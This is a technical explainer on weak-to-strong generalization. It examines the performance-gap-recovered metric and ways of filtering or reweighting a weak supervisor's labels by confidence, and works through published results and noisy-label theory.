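# Filtering and reweighting weak labels by confidence when training strong models

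## Training a strong model on a weaker model's labels

In supervised learning, a model learns to reproduce labels, which are the answers paired with example inputs. Nearly every set of labels contains some errors. People misread questions or lack the expertise to answer them, and the models that now supply many labels in place of people also make mistakes. A model trained on wrong labels may learn the mistakes along with the task.

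Weak-to-strong training is the special case in which a model, the strong student, learns from labels produced by a less capable source, the weak supervisor. These weak labels may be wrong. Developers would like to remove the wrong ones or reduce their effect, but without gold labels, which experimenters treat as correct, they must guess which are wrong from indirect signs, such as the supervisor's confidence. How much this guessing helps depends on the results without it, and the usual reference point for those results is an experiment that OpenAI published in December 2023.

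### The experiment

Developers steer chat models largely through human feedback, in which people judge the model's outputs and training reinforces the ones they prefer. This works as long as the judges can tell good outputs from bad. If a model far more capable than any person wrote a million lines of complicated code, nobody could reliably say whether the code was safe to run, and the judges would make errors they couldn't see. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) had no such model to test, so in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* they used a small model in place of the human judge and a large one in place of the superhuman model.

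For the language tasks, each dataset was split in half. A small pretrained model (one already trained on a large body of general text) served as the weak supervisor after finetuning on gold labels for the first half. Its predictions on the second half, which it had not seen, became the weak labels. A larger pretrained model finetuned on those weak labels was the strong student. The same large pretrained model was also finetuned on gold labels, and its score is the strong ceiling, a stand-in for everything the large model can do on the task. Gold labels are available for this last step and the final scoring only because people can already grade these tasks, and they would not exist for a truly superhuman model.

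The base models came from the GPT-4 family and spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. The tasks were chess puzzles, human preferences between chat responses, and 22 language datasets that the team converted to yes-or-no questions.

Burns and colleagues point out two weaknesses in using the experiment as a stand-in for human supervision. Large models learn from human text, so they may become very good at predicting what a human would say, including human errors, but they are not pretrained to predict a small model's errors. The large models had also probably seen questions similar to the test questions, with good human answers, during pretraining. Either difference would make the results look better than they would be with human supervisors.

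### Performance gap recovered

Burns and colleagues condensed the three scores into one number, the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

A PGR of 0 means the student does no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as it would if trained on gold labels.

A case from Guo and Yang (2024), in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment*, shows the arithmetic. The task is HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of commonsense in which the model picks the right ending for a sentence. Llama2-7B, an open model from Meta, served as weak supervisor and scored 0.801. Mistral-7B, a model of similar size but with a higher ceiling, scored 0.842 after training on Llama's labels and 0.902 after training on gold labels. The student gained 0.041 out of a possible 0.101, so it recovered about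 0.40 of the gap. (Guo and Yang give 0.403; the rounded accuracies come to 0.406.)

In the OpenAI experiment, the simplest procedure was naive training, which weights all the weak labels equally. Students trained this way beat their supervisors in almost every pairing. On the language tasks, the performance gap recovered (PGR) stayed above 20% even when the student had many orders of magnitude more compute than the supervisor, and GPT-4 with a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half the gap. On chess, the PGR could pass 40% when the two models were close in size, but it fell as the student grew and was near zero with the smallest supervisors. On the chat preferences it was roughly 10%. Adding an auxiliary confidence loss, a training term that reinforces the student's own confident predictions, raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest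 gap between the two models.

In April 2026, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic, reported results with a supervisor of 0.5 billion parameters and a student of 4 billion. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on chat preferences, including training only on the weak labels with high confidence. The best of these methods reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine of Anthropic's Claude agents, working in parallel for five days, then reached 0.97. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding.

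The 0.97 needs two qualifications. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and every score was based on gold labels, so they had guidance that a developer without gold labels would lack. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a point, which is within the noise.

### Why a student surpasses its supervisor, and why it may copy it

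Burns and colleagues suggest that a strong student can outperform its weak teacher because the weak labels need not teach it anything new. Pretraining has already given the large model most of the relevant ability, and the labels only have to indicate which task to apply it to. Labels that are right most of the time may be enough for that.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) proposes complementary knowledge as an explanation for how a student with 60% accuracy can learn from a supervisor with 70% accuracy and reach 75%. The two models are right about different questions, so the student can learn some of what the supervisor gets right and keep some of what it already got right.

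Theoretical work has found other ways a student can outperform its supervisor, in models simple enough to analyse. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients. A supervisor with too small a penalty fits the noise in its training data, and a student with a better penalty can partly correct this. They also show that in a nonlinear model, a student can learn a task's easy features from its supervisor and rely on its broader pretraining for the hard ones. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, conclude that gains are more likely when the student comes close to the supervisor's average prediction, in which the random effects of any one supervisor's training cancel out. These results don't prove that language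 models gain in the same way, but they show that the effect doesn't depend on any special property of language.

The training objective gives the student a reason to copy its supervisor, since it rewards agreement whether the supervisor is right or wrong. Given unlimited data, a student that fitted its labels perfectly would replicate the supervisor, with a performance gap recovered (PGR) of zero. Real training stops well short of that, but Burns and colleagues found clear signs of copying, with students often agreeing with their supervisors more frequently than the supervisors were right. If a supervisor is 70% accurate on yes-or-no questions, a student that answered everything correctly would agree with it 70% of the time, so any agreement above 70% has to include shared mistakes.

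When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy on gold labels often rose and then fell during training, sometimes within the first epoch. On the language tasks, stopping at the best point would have added about 15 percentage points of PGR over training to the end, but finding that point requires gold labels. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) reproduces the pattern in a small network. With 75 weak labels, the student fitted its training set perfectly and stayed close to its supervisor on new data, and with 2,000 it outperformed the supervisor. With 20,000, it improved early and then got worse as training went on.

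Which of the two outcomes occurs depends in good part on how easily the student can learn the supervisor's mistakes. In the OpenAI experiment, larger students agreed less with those mistakes than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to fit them. In an extreme test, the team made copying trivial by writing the supervisor's answer into each prompt, and the average PGR under naive training dropped from about 0.2 to 0.002.

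### When the ratio misleads

PGR is a ratio, so small changes in performance can shift it a lot when the gap in its denominator is small. The following results for naive training come from Guo and Yang. ETHICS questions are about whether a person's conduct was acceptable, and GSM8K contains grade-school math problems.

| Supervisor → student | Dataset | Weak supervisor | Student | Strong ceiling | PGR |
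|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B → Mistral-7B | HellaSwag | 0.801 | 0.842 | 0.902 | 0.403 |
| Llama2-7B → Llama2-13B | ETHICS | 0.790 | 0.672 | 0.842 | −2.250 |
| Mistral-7B → Llama3-8B | GSM8K | 0.116 | 0.092 | 0.126 | −2.432 |
| Mistral-7B → Llama3-8B | HellaSwag | 0.894 | 0.866 | 0.891 | invalid |

The second and third rows have similar PGRs, but the student's failure was much more serious on ETHICS, where it fell almost 12 points below its supervisor. On GSM8K it fell 2.4 points below, and the PGR is so low only because the ceiling was just one point above the supervisor. That point is about 13 of the 1,319 questions in the GSM8K test set, roughly the sampling error of either the supervisor's or the ceiling's accuracy alone. A PGR with such a small denominator carries very little information.

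In the last row, the supervisor scores higher than the ceiling. The formula gives about 9, which would suggest that the student did very well, even though it did worse than its supervisor. Guo and Yang rightly leave the cell blank. If the supervisor and ceiling scores were equal, the formula would divide by zero.

PGR can also exceed 1. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports a PGR of 120.50% on GSM8K for a student with 81.50% accuracy. Its figures imply a supervisor at about 74.8% and a ceiling at about 80.4%, so the student beat the ceiling by about one point. This is possible because the ceiling is the score that one model reached after one course of training on one set of gold answers, and other training data can produce a higher score. The supervisor was an off-the-shelf chat model rather than the usual small model finetuned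 on the task's gold labels, so the zero point of this PGR also differs slightly from the usual one.

Some percentages that look like PGR are measured from a different baseline. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) reports that models trained on easy questions with correct labels usually recovered 70% to 100% of the gap on hard questions. That gap starts from the strong model's score before any finetuning, and the formula does not include a weak supervisor. Suppose a supervisor scores 0.60, the strong model before finetuning 0.70, the student 0.76 and the ceiling 0.80. The PGR is 0.16/0.20, or 80%, while the recovery measured from the strong model before finetuning is 0.06/0.10, or 60%. If training had achieved nothing and left the student at 0.70, the PGR would still be 50%.

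A real weakness of PGR is that it can credit the weak labels with ability that the student had before it saw them. On chess, some students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same model with no finetuning. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) proposes the outperforming ratio, which compares the student with a strong model trained directly on the small gold set. If the student does worse, the developer should use the gold labels instead. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) defines PGR but reports test accuracy to give more detail. The safest practice is to report all the accuracies, including that of the student before finetuning, next to any ratio.

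### Two remedies for wrong labels

Dropping and reweighting both use a confidence score, a number for each weak label that should rise with the chance that the label is correct. Dropping discards every label whose score is below a threshold. Reweighting keeps every example but multiplies its loss (the penalty that training tries to reduce) by a weight that grows with the score. In both cases the student minimises a weighted average of its losses. Naive training gives every example a weight of 1, dropping allows only 0 and 1, and reweighting also allows values in between. Guo and Yang, who tested both, note that dropping leaves the training procedure unchanged and therefore stable, while reweighting loses no data but may converge more slowly. Both methods are limited by the quality of the score, because a wrong label that the supervisor gave with full confidence will be kept at any threshold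 and given full weight.

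## What a confidence threshold keeps and what it costs

Two shares describe what a threshold t does to a pool of N weak labels:

coverage = (labels scoring at least t) / N

purity = (correct labels scoring at least t) / (labels scoring at least t)

A developer can always compute coverage, but needs gold labels for at least a sample to measure purity. With no threshold, coverage is 1 and purity is the supervisor's accuracy. As the threshold t rises, coverage falls or stays the same, and purity should rise if the score is at all correlated with correctness.

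The trade-off between coverage and purity is older than weak-to-strong training. *FixMatch* (2020), in which an image classifier labels unlabeled pictures for its own further training, tracks a "mask rate" (1 minus coverage) and an "impurity" (1 minus purity). *SoftMatch* (2023) describes the same trade-off as quantity versus quality.

### Scores in use

The simplest confidence score is the probability the supervisor assigns to its own answer. Long answers get low probabilities just because they are long, so *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) adjusts the log-probability for length.

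Guo and Yang measure the supervisor's confidence by the entropy of its answers to reworded prompts. They ask it each question several times, changing the wording or the order of the answer choices. In their example, five versions of one question get the answers 2%, 5%, 10%, 10% and 5%. The shares are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, and the entropy (minus the sum of each share times its natural logarithm) is about 1.05. Five identical answers would give 0, and five different ones 1.61. High entropy means low confidence, so the developer keeps the labels whose entropy is below the cut-off. On all four of their datasets, the weak labels became steadily less accurate as entropy rose.

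Agreement among sampled answers works in much the same way. The supervisor answers one prompt several times, and the score is the share of answers that match the most common one. Self-reported confidence takes less computation, since the developer only asks the supervisor how sure it is. A developer can also train a small classifier on the supervisor's hidden states (the numbers inside the network as it produces an answer) to estimate the chance that the answer is right. Training the classifier requires some gold labels, though not necessarily from the target task.

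Selecting weak labels by some of these scores can work worse than selecting them at random. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained students on chess puzzles labeled by Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, and gave every method the same number of examples. A student with 14 billion parameters reached 38.1% accuracy with randomly selected labels, 37.5% with labels selected by answer probability, 33.4% by self-reported confidence, and 44.1% by a hidden-state classifier. For a student with 4 billion parameters, random selection gave 27.0%. All three scores beat that, and answer probability did best at 36.9%. A score can therefore beat random selection for one student and do worse than it for another, even with the same supervisor and task.

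### Ranking and calibration

A score ranks well if correct labels tend to score above wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that a random correct label scores higher than a random wrong one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A score is calibrated if it matches the probability that a label is correct, so that 90% of labels scored 0.9 are correct. Researchers measure calibration with the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between mean score and accuracy across groups of labels with similar scores.

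Scores can rank labels well without being calibrated, and the reverse is also true. Halving every score in a calibrated set leaves the ranking unchanged, but a label with a 90% chance of being correct now has a score of 0.45. If every label in a pool that is 70% correct gets a score of 0.7, the scores are perfectly calibrated but can't be used to separate correct labels from incorrect ones.

The purity of the kept labels depends on the share that were correct before filtering as well as on how well the confidence score ranks them. The hidden-state classifier of Uzunoğlu and colleagues had similar AUCs on two sets of mathematics problems, 0.83 on Omni-MATH and 0.84 on MATH, but 69% of the kept labels were correct on Omni-MATH and 95% on MATH. The supervisors differed, and the share of correct labels before filtering probably did too. Suppose a filter keeps 60% of the correct labels and 10%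 of the wrong ones. It would raise the share of correct labels from 80% to 96% in one pool, but from 30% to only 72% in another.

### Three kinds of cut-off

| Rule | Example | What the developer fixes in advance | What the score must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute cut-off | Keep scores of at least 0.9 | The lowest acceptable chance of being correct | Rank well and be calibrated |
| Percentile | Keep the top half | Coverage | Rank well |
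| Fixed number | Keep the top 5,000 | Size of the training set | Rank well |

With calibrated scores, purity equals the average score of the kept labels, so it is never below the cut-off and usually well above it. If the scores are spread evenly from 0.5 to 1, an absolute cut-off of 0.8 gives 0.9 purity and 40% coverage. If the supervisor is overconfident, so that only 70% of the labels it scores at 0.9 are correct, the same cut-off keeps far more wrong labels, and this can't be detected from the scores alone.

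An absolute cut-off also doesn't let the developer choose how much of the pool to keep. Uzunoğlu and colleagues aimed for at most 10% wrong labels, and the resulting cut-off of 0.895 kept 16.1% of the pool. They found this cut-off using gold labels from the target task. A developer who can do that no longer needs calibrated confidence scores, because the cut-off only has to mark the right place in the ranking.

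A percentile rule depends only on the ranking of the scores, so halving every score would change nothing. Guo and Yang keep the half of their data with the lowest entropy. The rule's weakness is that it keeps the same share whether the supervisor is right 95% of the time or 30%. Ties can also prevent it from keeping the intended share. With five answers per question, the entropy can take only seven values. If 60% of the questions get five identical answers, the median entropy is 0, and a rule that keeps everything at or below the median keeps 60% of the data.

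Lang, Vijayaraghavan and Sontag (2022) found in *Training Subset Selection for Weak Supervision* that the ranking itself can also fail. Their weak labels came mostly from simple rules, such as marking a review as positive if it contains the word "good", and they tried five ways of combining the rules' votes. Entropy did especially badly with a plain majority vote, whose scores they describe as badly miscalibrated. The order of the scores must have been poor too, because they kept a top fraction of the labels and so used only the order. This is probably because a review on which a single rule fires gets a unanimous vote, and therefore the same entropy as a review on which every rule agrees. For all five ways of combining votes, they got subsets with more accurate labels than entropy gave by checking whether each example had the same label as the examples most similar to it, as measured by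 a pretrained model.

Keeping a fixed number of labels is the same as keeping a fixed percentage as long as the pool stays the same size. If the pool grows from 10,000 labels to 100,000, keeping the top 5,000 means a coverage of 5% instead of 50%, and normally a higher purity. Experimenters favor a fixed number because it holds the quantity of data constant, but the comparison then leaves out the data lost to filtering. Uzunoğlu and colleagues gave the random baseline only as many labels as the filtered set, whereas a developer who did not filter could train on the whole pool. Guo and Yang included each question in several wordings, which made their filtered sets larger than the unfiltered baseline. In a second version, they cut the filtered sets to the baseline's size. Both designs test whether the selected labels are better, but not how much a developer with one limited pool loses by discarding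 the rest.

### Why purer labels can teach less

A threshold discards correct labels along with wrong ones. To weigh the loss against the gain in purity, it helps to know how many clean labels a set of noisy ones is worth. For yes-or-no labels with a random error rate e, the answer is roughly

worth = n(1 − 2e)²

*An Average Classification Algorithm* (van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson, 2015) analyses a very simple learner, the mean classifier, which shows where this comes from. Each input is a vector of features, and the two labels are +1 and −1. The classifier multiplies each vector by its label and averages the results. It labels a new input +1 if the input's dot product with that average is positive, and −1 otherwise.

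With clean labels, the average converges to some vector w as the number of examples grows. If each label is instead flipped with probability e, regardless of the input, a share 1 − e of the examples still contributes w on average and a share e contributes −w, so the average converges to (1 − e)w − ew = (1 − 2e)w. When e is below 1/2, this vector is shorter than w but points in the same direction, so with unlimited data the classifier makes the same predictions.

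With n examples, the average misses its target by a random amount proportional to 1/√n. Flipping a label reverses a vector without changing its length, so this noise is about as large as it would be with clean labels. The signal is multiplied by 1 − 2e, so the signal-to-noise ratio is proportional to (1 − 2e)√n. With m clean labels the ratio is proportional to √m, so n noisy labels are worth about m = n(1 − 2e)² clean ones. This approximation is close when each example is only weak evidence. If the pattern is so clear that a few clean examples would be enough to learn it, noisy labels are worth less than the formula gives.

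The same factor appears when a learner picks among candidate models by counting their errors. A model with a true error rate R disagrees with the flipped labels at a rate of R(1 − 2e) + e. Random flips therefore leave the expected order of the models unchanged, as Diochnos (2026) explains in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*. But they multiply the gap between any two models by 1 − 2e, so detecting it takes 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many examples. *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) proves that, in the worst case, the number of examples required grows at least this fast even for a learner with a quantum computer, so a better algorithm cannot avoid the increase in general.

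In a hypothetical example, a supervisor labels 10,000 inputs with a 30% error rate, and the labels it is most confident in are more accurate than the rest.

| Labels kept | Error rate | Worth in clean labels |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 30% | 1,600 |
| Surest 5,000 | 15% | 2,450 |
| Surest 1,000 | 2% | 922 |

The intermediate threshold works best. The strictest one gives almost perfect labels, but too few of them. Of the 5,000 labels that the intermediate threshold drops, 2,250 (45%) are wrong, so they are little better than coin flips and worth only about 50 clean labels on their own. Including them at equal weight lowers the worth of the better half from 2,450 clean labels to 1,600.

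The formula also implies that adding another label helps only if its chance of being correct is above the midpoint between 50% and the purity of the labels already kept. At a purity of 85%, that midpoint is 67.5%, much lower than the 90% or 95% a cautious developer might choose. This test requires calibrated scores because it compares probabilities.

Reweighting can do slightly better than any threshold here. For the mean classifier, the best weight for a label with error rate e is proportional to 1 − 2e, and with these weights the worths of separate groups add up. The 1,000 most confident labels, the next 4,000 (18.25% wrong) and the last 5,000 are then worth about 2,585 together, compared with 2,450 for the intermediate threshold. A coarse threshold captures most of the benefit, and gaining the extra 5% requires knowing each group's error rate.

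Filtering can help in this example because the formula squares 1 − 2e. In *Learning in the Presence of Corruption*, van Rooyen and Williamson (2015) derive a general upper limit on the worth of many kinds of corrupted data. For random flips, the limit for n noisy labels is about n(1 − 2e) clean ones, without the square. If that limit were the actual worth, the full pool of 10,000 would count as 4,000 clean labels and the surest 5,000 as 3,500, and filtering would help only if the dropped labels were wrong more than half the time.

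*Who Said What* (2017) tests the idea using mutual information, which measures how much a noisy label reveals about the true one. By this measure, 60,000 labels for handwritten digits, only 20% of them correct, should be worth about 1,148 clean labels. In practice, about 1,000 clean labels gave similar results. For tasks with c classes and error rate e, *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) gives the shrinking factor as 1 − ec/(c − 1). Multiplying the 60,000 digit labels by the square of this factor gives about 740, which is low but of the right order. For the invented pool, mutual information gives 1,187, 1,951 and 859, so the intermediate threshold still has the highest value.

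Lang and colleagues found that using every weak label was nearly always worse than using a selected subset, by up to 19 percentage points. However, they used gold labels to choose the size of the subset and could choose to keep everything, so the procedure could hardly do much worse than no filtering. In a synthetic test, *You can't handle the (dirty) truth* (2024) found that a confidence cut-off of 0.8 beat both 0.9 and 0.5, though a second cut-off, on uncertainty, changed at the same time. The 0.8 cut-off also produced more accurate labels than 0.9 did. In that setting the model trains on its own labels, so the threshold affects the quality of later labels as well as which current ones are kept.

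### When the rule fails

The formula assumes that errors are random and that the kept inputs resemble the dropped ones. *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (2015) describes the standard version of random error, in which the inputs stay the same and each label flips independently with the same probability. Li and Zhu (2024), in *Noisy Label Processing for Classification*, note that researchers use this noise as a baseline because it is easy to generate. They add that it does not model real labeling errors well, since some images are much easier to mislabel than others. A weak supervisor's mistakes often follow a pattern too, and if the student can copy that pattern, more examples will not average it out.

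The rule can still hold when label error rates differ between inputs. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* shows that true and measured error are still linearly related if the model's accuracy on an input is unrelated to how reliable that input's label is. This condition is unlikely to hold in weak-to-strong training, because questions that are hard for the supervisor are often hard for the student too.

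The assumption about inputs fails because confident labels tend to be for easy questions. In the chess experiments of Uzunoğlu and colleagues, the hidden-state classifier favored puzzles with low difficulty ratings. To separate the effect of difficulty from that of correct labels, they drew random puzzles with the same mix of ratings as the filtered set, which kept purity about the same as without filtering. Compared with an ordinary random selection, the easier mix raised the accuracy of the 1.7-billion and 4-billion-parameter students by 2.7 points each, but lowered that of the 8-billion student by 1.0 point and the 14-billion student by 2.2.

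They also put gold labels on the puzzles that the classifier had selected, and compared the result with training on the same number of gold labels from the ordinary pool. The formula predicts no difference, since both sets are entirely correct. With the selected puzzles, the 14-billion-parameter student scored 43.6% instead of 39.9% and the 1.7-billion-parameter student scored 24.8% instead of 23.0%, while the two students between them in size did about a point worse. The choice of inputs can therefore matter as much as the share of correct labels, and neither coverage nor purity measures the effect of that choice.

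## Dropping inconsistent answers or giving them less weight

Guo and Yang tried both dropping and reweighting on the same weak labels, so the two methods can be compared directly. They measured confidence by how consistently the supervisor answered several versions of a question, which requires neither gold labels nor access to the supervisor's internals.

### From repeated questions to weights

The versions of a multiple-choice question differ in the order of the choices, and OpenAI's GPT-4o writes the versions of a math problem. If the supervisor answers N versions of a question, the share of answer y is

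p(y) = (versions answered y) / N

The paper gives no value for N, though its worked example has five versions.

The dropping method keeps a question if the entropy of these shares, −Σ p(y) ln p(y), is at or below the dataset median. All versions of a kept question enter the training set, each with the supervisor's answer to that version. The rule drops whole questions, so inconsistent answers can remain. For example, four matching answers and one different answer give an entropy of 0.50. If the median is higher than that, the student trains on the different answer at full weight.

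The reweighting method keeps every question and gives each answer a weight:

w(y) = exp(p(y)/T) / Σ exp(p(z)/T)

The sum runs over the distinct answers z to that question. T is a temperature, which Guo and Yang set to 0.2. A lower value favors the most common answer more heavily. The student's loss on the question is the ordinary loss times the weight, averaged over the N versions.

Suppose four of five answers agree. The exponentials are exp(4) = 54.6 and exp(1) = 2.7, so the weights are about 0.95 for the common answer and 0.05 for the stray one. The common answer's weight is counted four times, once for each appearance, so the stray answer ends up with about 1% of the question's total weight, compared with 20% if every answer counted equally. The table shows the same calculation for other splits.

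| Answers | Weight of each answer | Most common answer's share of the question's weight | Question's weight relative to a unanimous one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 alike | 1 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 4 and 1 | 0.95, 0.05 | 99% | 0.77 |
| 3 and 2 | 0.73, 0.27 | 80% | 0.55 |
| 5 and 5 (ten versions) | 0.50, 0.50 | 50% (tie) | 0.50 |
| 2, 2 and 1 | 0.42, 0.42, 0.16 | 46% each (tie) | 0.37 |
| 5 different | 0.20 each | 20% each (tie) | 0.20 |

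Questions that the supervisor answers inconsistently have less influence overall, so this method also filters mildly. It doesn't break ties, however, so when the supervisor splits evenly between two answers, the student trains on both, each at half weight.

Repeating a question would be a much stronger check if the errors were independent. *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (2019) bounds the error of a majority vote by 2exp(−n(1 − 2e)²/2) for n labels with average error rate e, assuming that the labelers err independently. With 100 labelers who are each wrong 30% of the time, the majority is wrong less than 0.1% of the time. The bound doesn't apply to asking one supervisor 100 times, because a misconception it holds will turn up in most of its answers.

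### The best weight when errors are random

The weight that a label deserves follows from the mean classifier, the simple learner that averages its labeled examples. Suppose the labels come in groups, where a group has n labels, an error rate e and a weight w. The signal in the weighted average is proportional to Σ nw(1 − 2e), and the noise is proportional to the square root of Σ nw². The worth in clean labels is the square of their ratio:

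worth = (Σ nw(1 − 2e))² / Σ nw²

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most Σ n(1 − 2e)² and reaches that limit when w is proportional to 1 − 2e. Labels that are wrong half the time therefore get no weight, and labels that are wrong more often get negative weight, which means training the student towards the opposite answer.

The table applies the formula to the invented pool of 10,000 labels, with error rates of 2%, 18.25% and 45% in its three bands.

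| Weighting | Surest 1,000 | Next 4,000 | Last 5,000 | Worth in clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1,600 |
| Chance of being correct | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 2,106 |
| Log-odds of being correct | 3.89 | 1.50 | 0.20 | 2,401 |
| Best threshold | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2,450 |
| 1 − 2e | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.10 | 2,585 |

The ideal weights gain 135 clean labels over the best threshold. Only 50 of these come from the half of the pool that the threshold drops, and the other 85 come from giving the 1,000 most confident labels more weight than the next 4,000. Weighting each label by its chance of being correct (second row) does worse than a plain threshold, because it gives a label with about a 50% chance of being correct more than half the weight of a nearly certain one.

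Li and Yu (2014), in *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing*, derive the same weight for a different problem, combining the votes of workers of unequal accuracy. Their bound on the error rate is lowest when each worker's vote is weighted in proportion to La − 1, where L is the number of possible answers and a is the worker's accuracy. With two answers this equals 1 − 2e, and with four it reaches zero at 25%, the accuracy of a guess. They also show that the best possible voting rule uses the log-odds of a worker's accuracy, which are nearly proportional to La − 1 for workers a little better than chance but grow without limit as accuracy approaches 100%. For the mean classifier, log-odds give too much weight to the most confident band, as the table shows.

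Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the share p of the common answer equals its chance of being correct. If the student trains on all N versions with equal weights, a share p of them pulls toward the common answer and a share 1 − p pulls toward the other. The net pull is 2p − 1, which is exactly the ideal weight. The softmax weights raise the pull above this ideal, from 0.60 to 0.75 for a four-to-one split and from 0.20 to 0.33 for a three-to-two split. The softmax therefore helps only if the supervisor's common answers are right more often than their shares suggest.

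Two contradictory labels do not cancel out under cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models. An evenly split pair trains the student to give each answer half the probability. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) considers a weighted loss under which a uniformly random label gives every model the same loss and so has no effect on training, but this requires the losses on the two answers to add up to a constant.

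Theory supports using a single noise cut-off when dropping labels. In *Learning from Data of Variable Quality*, Crammer, Kearns and Wortman (2005) study a learner that has several datasets with known noise rates and weights every example equally. Their error bound is always lowest when the learner uses all the data from the cleanest datasets, up to some point, and none from the rest. They simulated 12 datasets, ranging from 20 labels with 0.1% noise to 5,000 with 50% noise. Minimizing the bound gave the correct stopping point, after the eighth dataset. This kept 3,670 of the 15,170 labels, and the trained model was wrong on 1.8% of new examples.

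The clean-label formula would have kept more labels, 7,170 in ten piles, with noise rates of up to 30%. The simulated task was a fixed rule with no randomness, so the student could learn a lot from a few clean examples. The formula overrates noisy labels in such cases. The best cut-off may also be stricter than the formula implies when the student already partly knows the task from pretraining.

### Results on four datasets

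Guo and Yang used Llama2-7B to supervise Llama2-13B, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B, and Mistral-7B to supervise Llama3-8B. They trained each pair on HellaSwag, ETHICS, GSM8K and MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, which makes 16 comparisons with naive training. The columns separate runs on all the data from runs on data cut to the size of the naive training set. The gains below are in percentage points of accuracy, averaged over the four pairs.

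| | Dropping, equal size | Dropping, all data | Reweighting, equal size | Reweighting, all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better than naive | 14 | 14 | 13 | 14 |
| Same | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Worse | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Mean gain, HellaSwag | +1.4 | +3.6 | −0.3 | +3.0 |
| Mean gain, MMLU | +0.8 | +1.2 | +2.9 | +2.5 |
| Mean gain, ETHICS | +14.6 | +14.3 | +7.1 | +13.6 |
| Mean gain, GSM8K | +0.6 | +0.7 | +0.6 | +1.3 |

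Most of the improvement is on ETHICS, even though the win counts look decisive. On the other three datasets, each method gains about 1 to 2 points on average.

On ETHICS, Llama2-13B was not the only student to score below its supervisor after naive training. Llama2-7B's other two students scored 0.734 and 0.605 against its 0.790, and Mistral-7B's student scored 0.669 against 0.894. Copied mistakes cannot explain a fall to 0.605 on questions with two possible answers, because a student that only copied its supervisor would match its score. The task was not too hard either, since the same students scored between 0.842 and 0.898 with gold labels. Something else went wrong in these runs, and dropping inconsistent questions repaired much of it, with scores of 0.804 to 0.829 at equal size. However, this gain is a recovery from a broken baseline, and naive students in the OpenAI experiment rarely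 fell below their supervisors.

Dropping also had its clearest advantage over reweighting on ETHICS, where it did better in all four equal-size pairs, by 5 to 10 points. The number of answer choices may explain this. Two choices have only two orderings, so if Guo and Yang used the procedure they describe for multiple-choice questions, the supervisor's answers could only agree or split evenly. Dropping removes the split questions, while reweighting keeps both contradictory answers at half weight. On MMLU, reweighting did better in all four equal-size pairs, by 0.3 to 3.9 points.

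The GSM8K results carry little information because every accuracy, even with gold labels, is between 5.5% and 12.6%. The prompt format puts the number on the first line and the explanation on the second, so the models must answer before they can work anything out. Llama2-7B was right 5.8% of the time, so about 94% of its weak labels were probably wrong. Dropping inconsistent answers beat naive training in seven of eight GSM8K comparisons, but never by more than 1.3 points, and the sampling error of such a difference is about 1 point. Reweighting produced one larger gain, from 9.2% to 12.4% for Llama3-8B supervised by Mistral-7B.

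Dropping inconsistent answers did the clearest harm on MMLU with Mistral-7B as the student, where the score fell from 0.509 to 0.458. A smaller sample of the same filtered data gave 0.509. Other scores also moved by about five points when only the amount of filtered data changed. With more data, Llama2-13B fell from 0.813 to 0.765 on ETHICS and rose from 0.446 to 0.500 on MMLU. Guo and Yang report one run for each setting, without error bars, so random variation could account for some of these shifts. Of the 14 wins for dropping in comparisons with equal-size training sets, only five exceed a rough margin of five points, and four of those are on ETHICS.

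The 16 comparisons are not independent. Llama2-7B was the weak supervisor in three of the four model pairs, so the comparisons use only eight sets of weak labels, and one lucky set would produce several wins.

Guo and Yang write that reweighting often approaches or even exceeds the strong ceiling. It exceeded the ceiling only once, when Llama3-8B scored 0.899 on HellaSwag, and in that model pair the supervisor had already beaten the ceiling.

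Two gaps in the design make it hard to tell what produced the gains. The paper reports only one threshold, the median, and one temperature, although the best share to keep should depend on supervisor accuracy, which ranges from 6% to 89%. It also lacks a run where the student trains on every version of every question with equal weights. That student would see more varied wording and, by the calculation above, would already give contested questions less influence. Cutting the data to equal size does not replace this run, because the sample still comes from the reworded and reordered questions.

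### Later tests of similar methods

Later papers test related methods but do not repeat these experiments. In the closest one, Shi and colleagues let the supervisor reason step by step, sample ten answers to each math problem, filter the problems by how well the answers agree, and use the most common answer as the label. With Llama 3 8B Instruct as supervisor and Llama 3 70B as student, accuracy rose from 75.2% to 80.3% on GSM8K and from 18.2% to 34.0% on MATH, a set of harder competition problems. With a pair of Deepseek models, it rose from 62.4% to 71.1% on GSM8K and from 16.8% to 21.2% on MATH.

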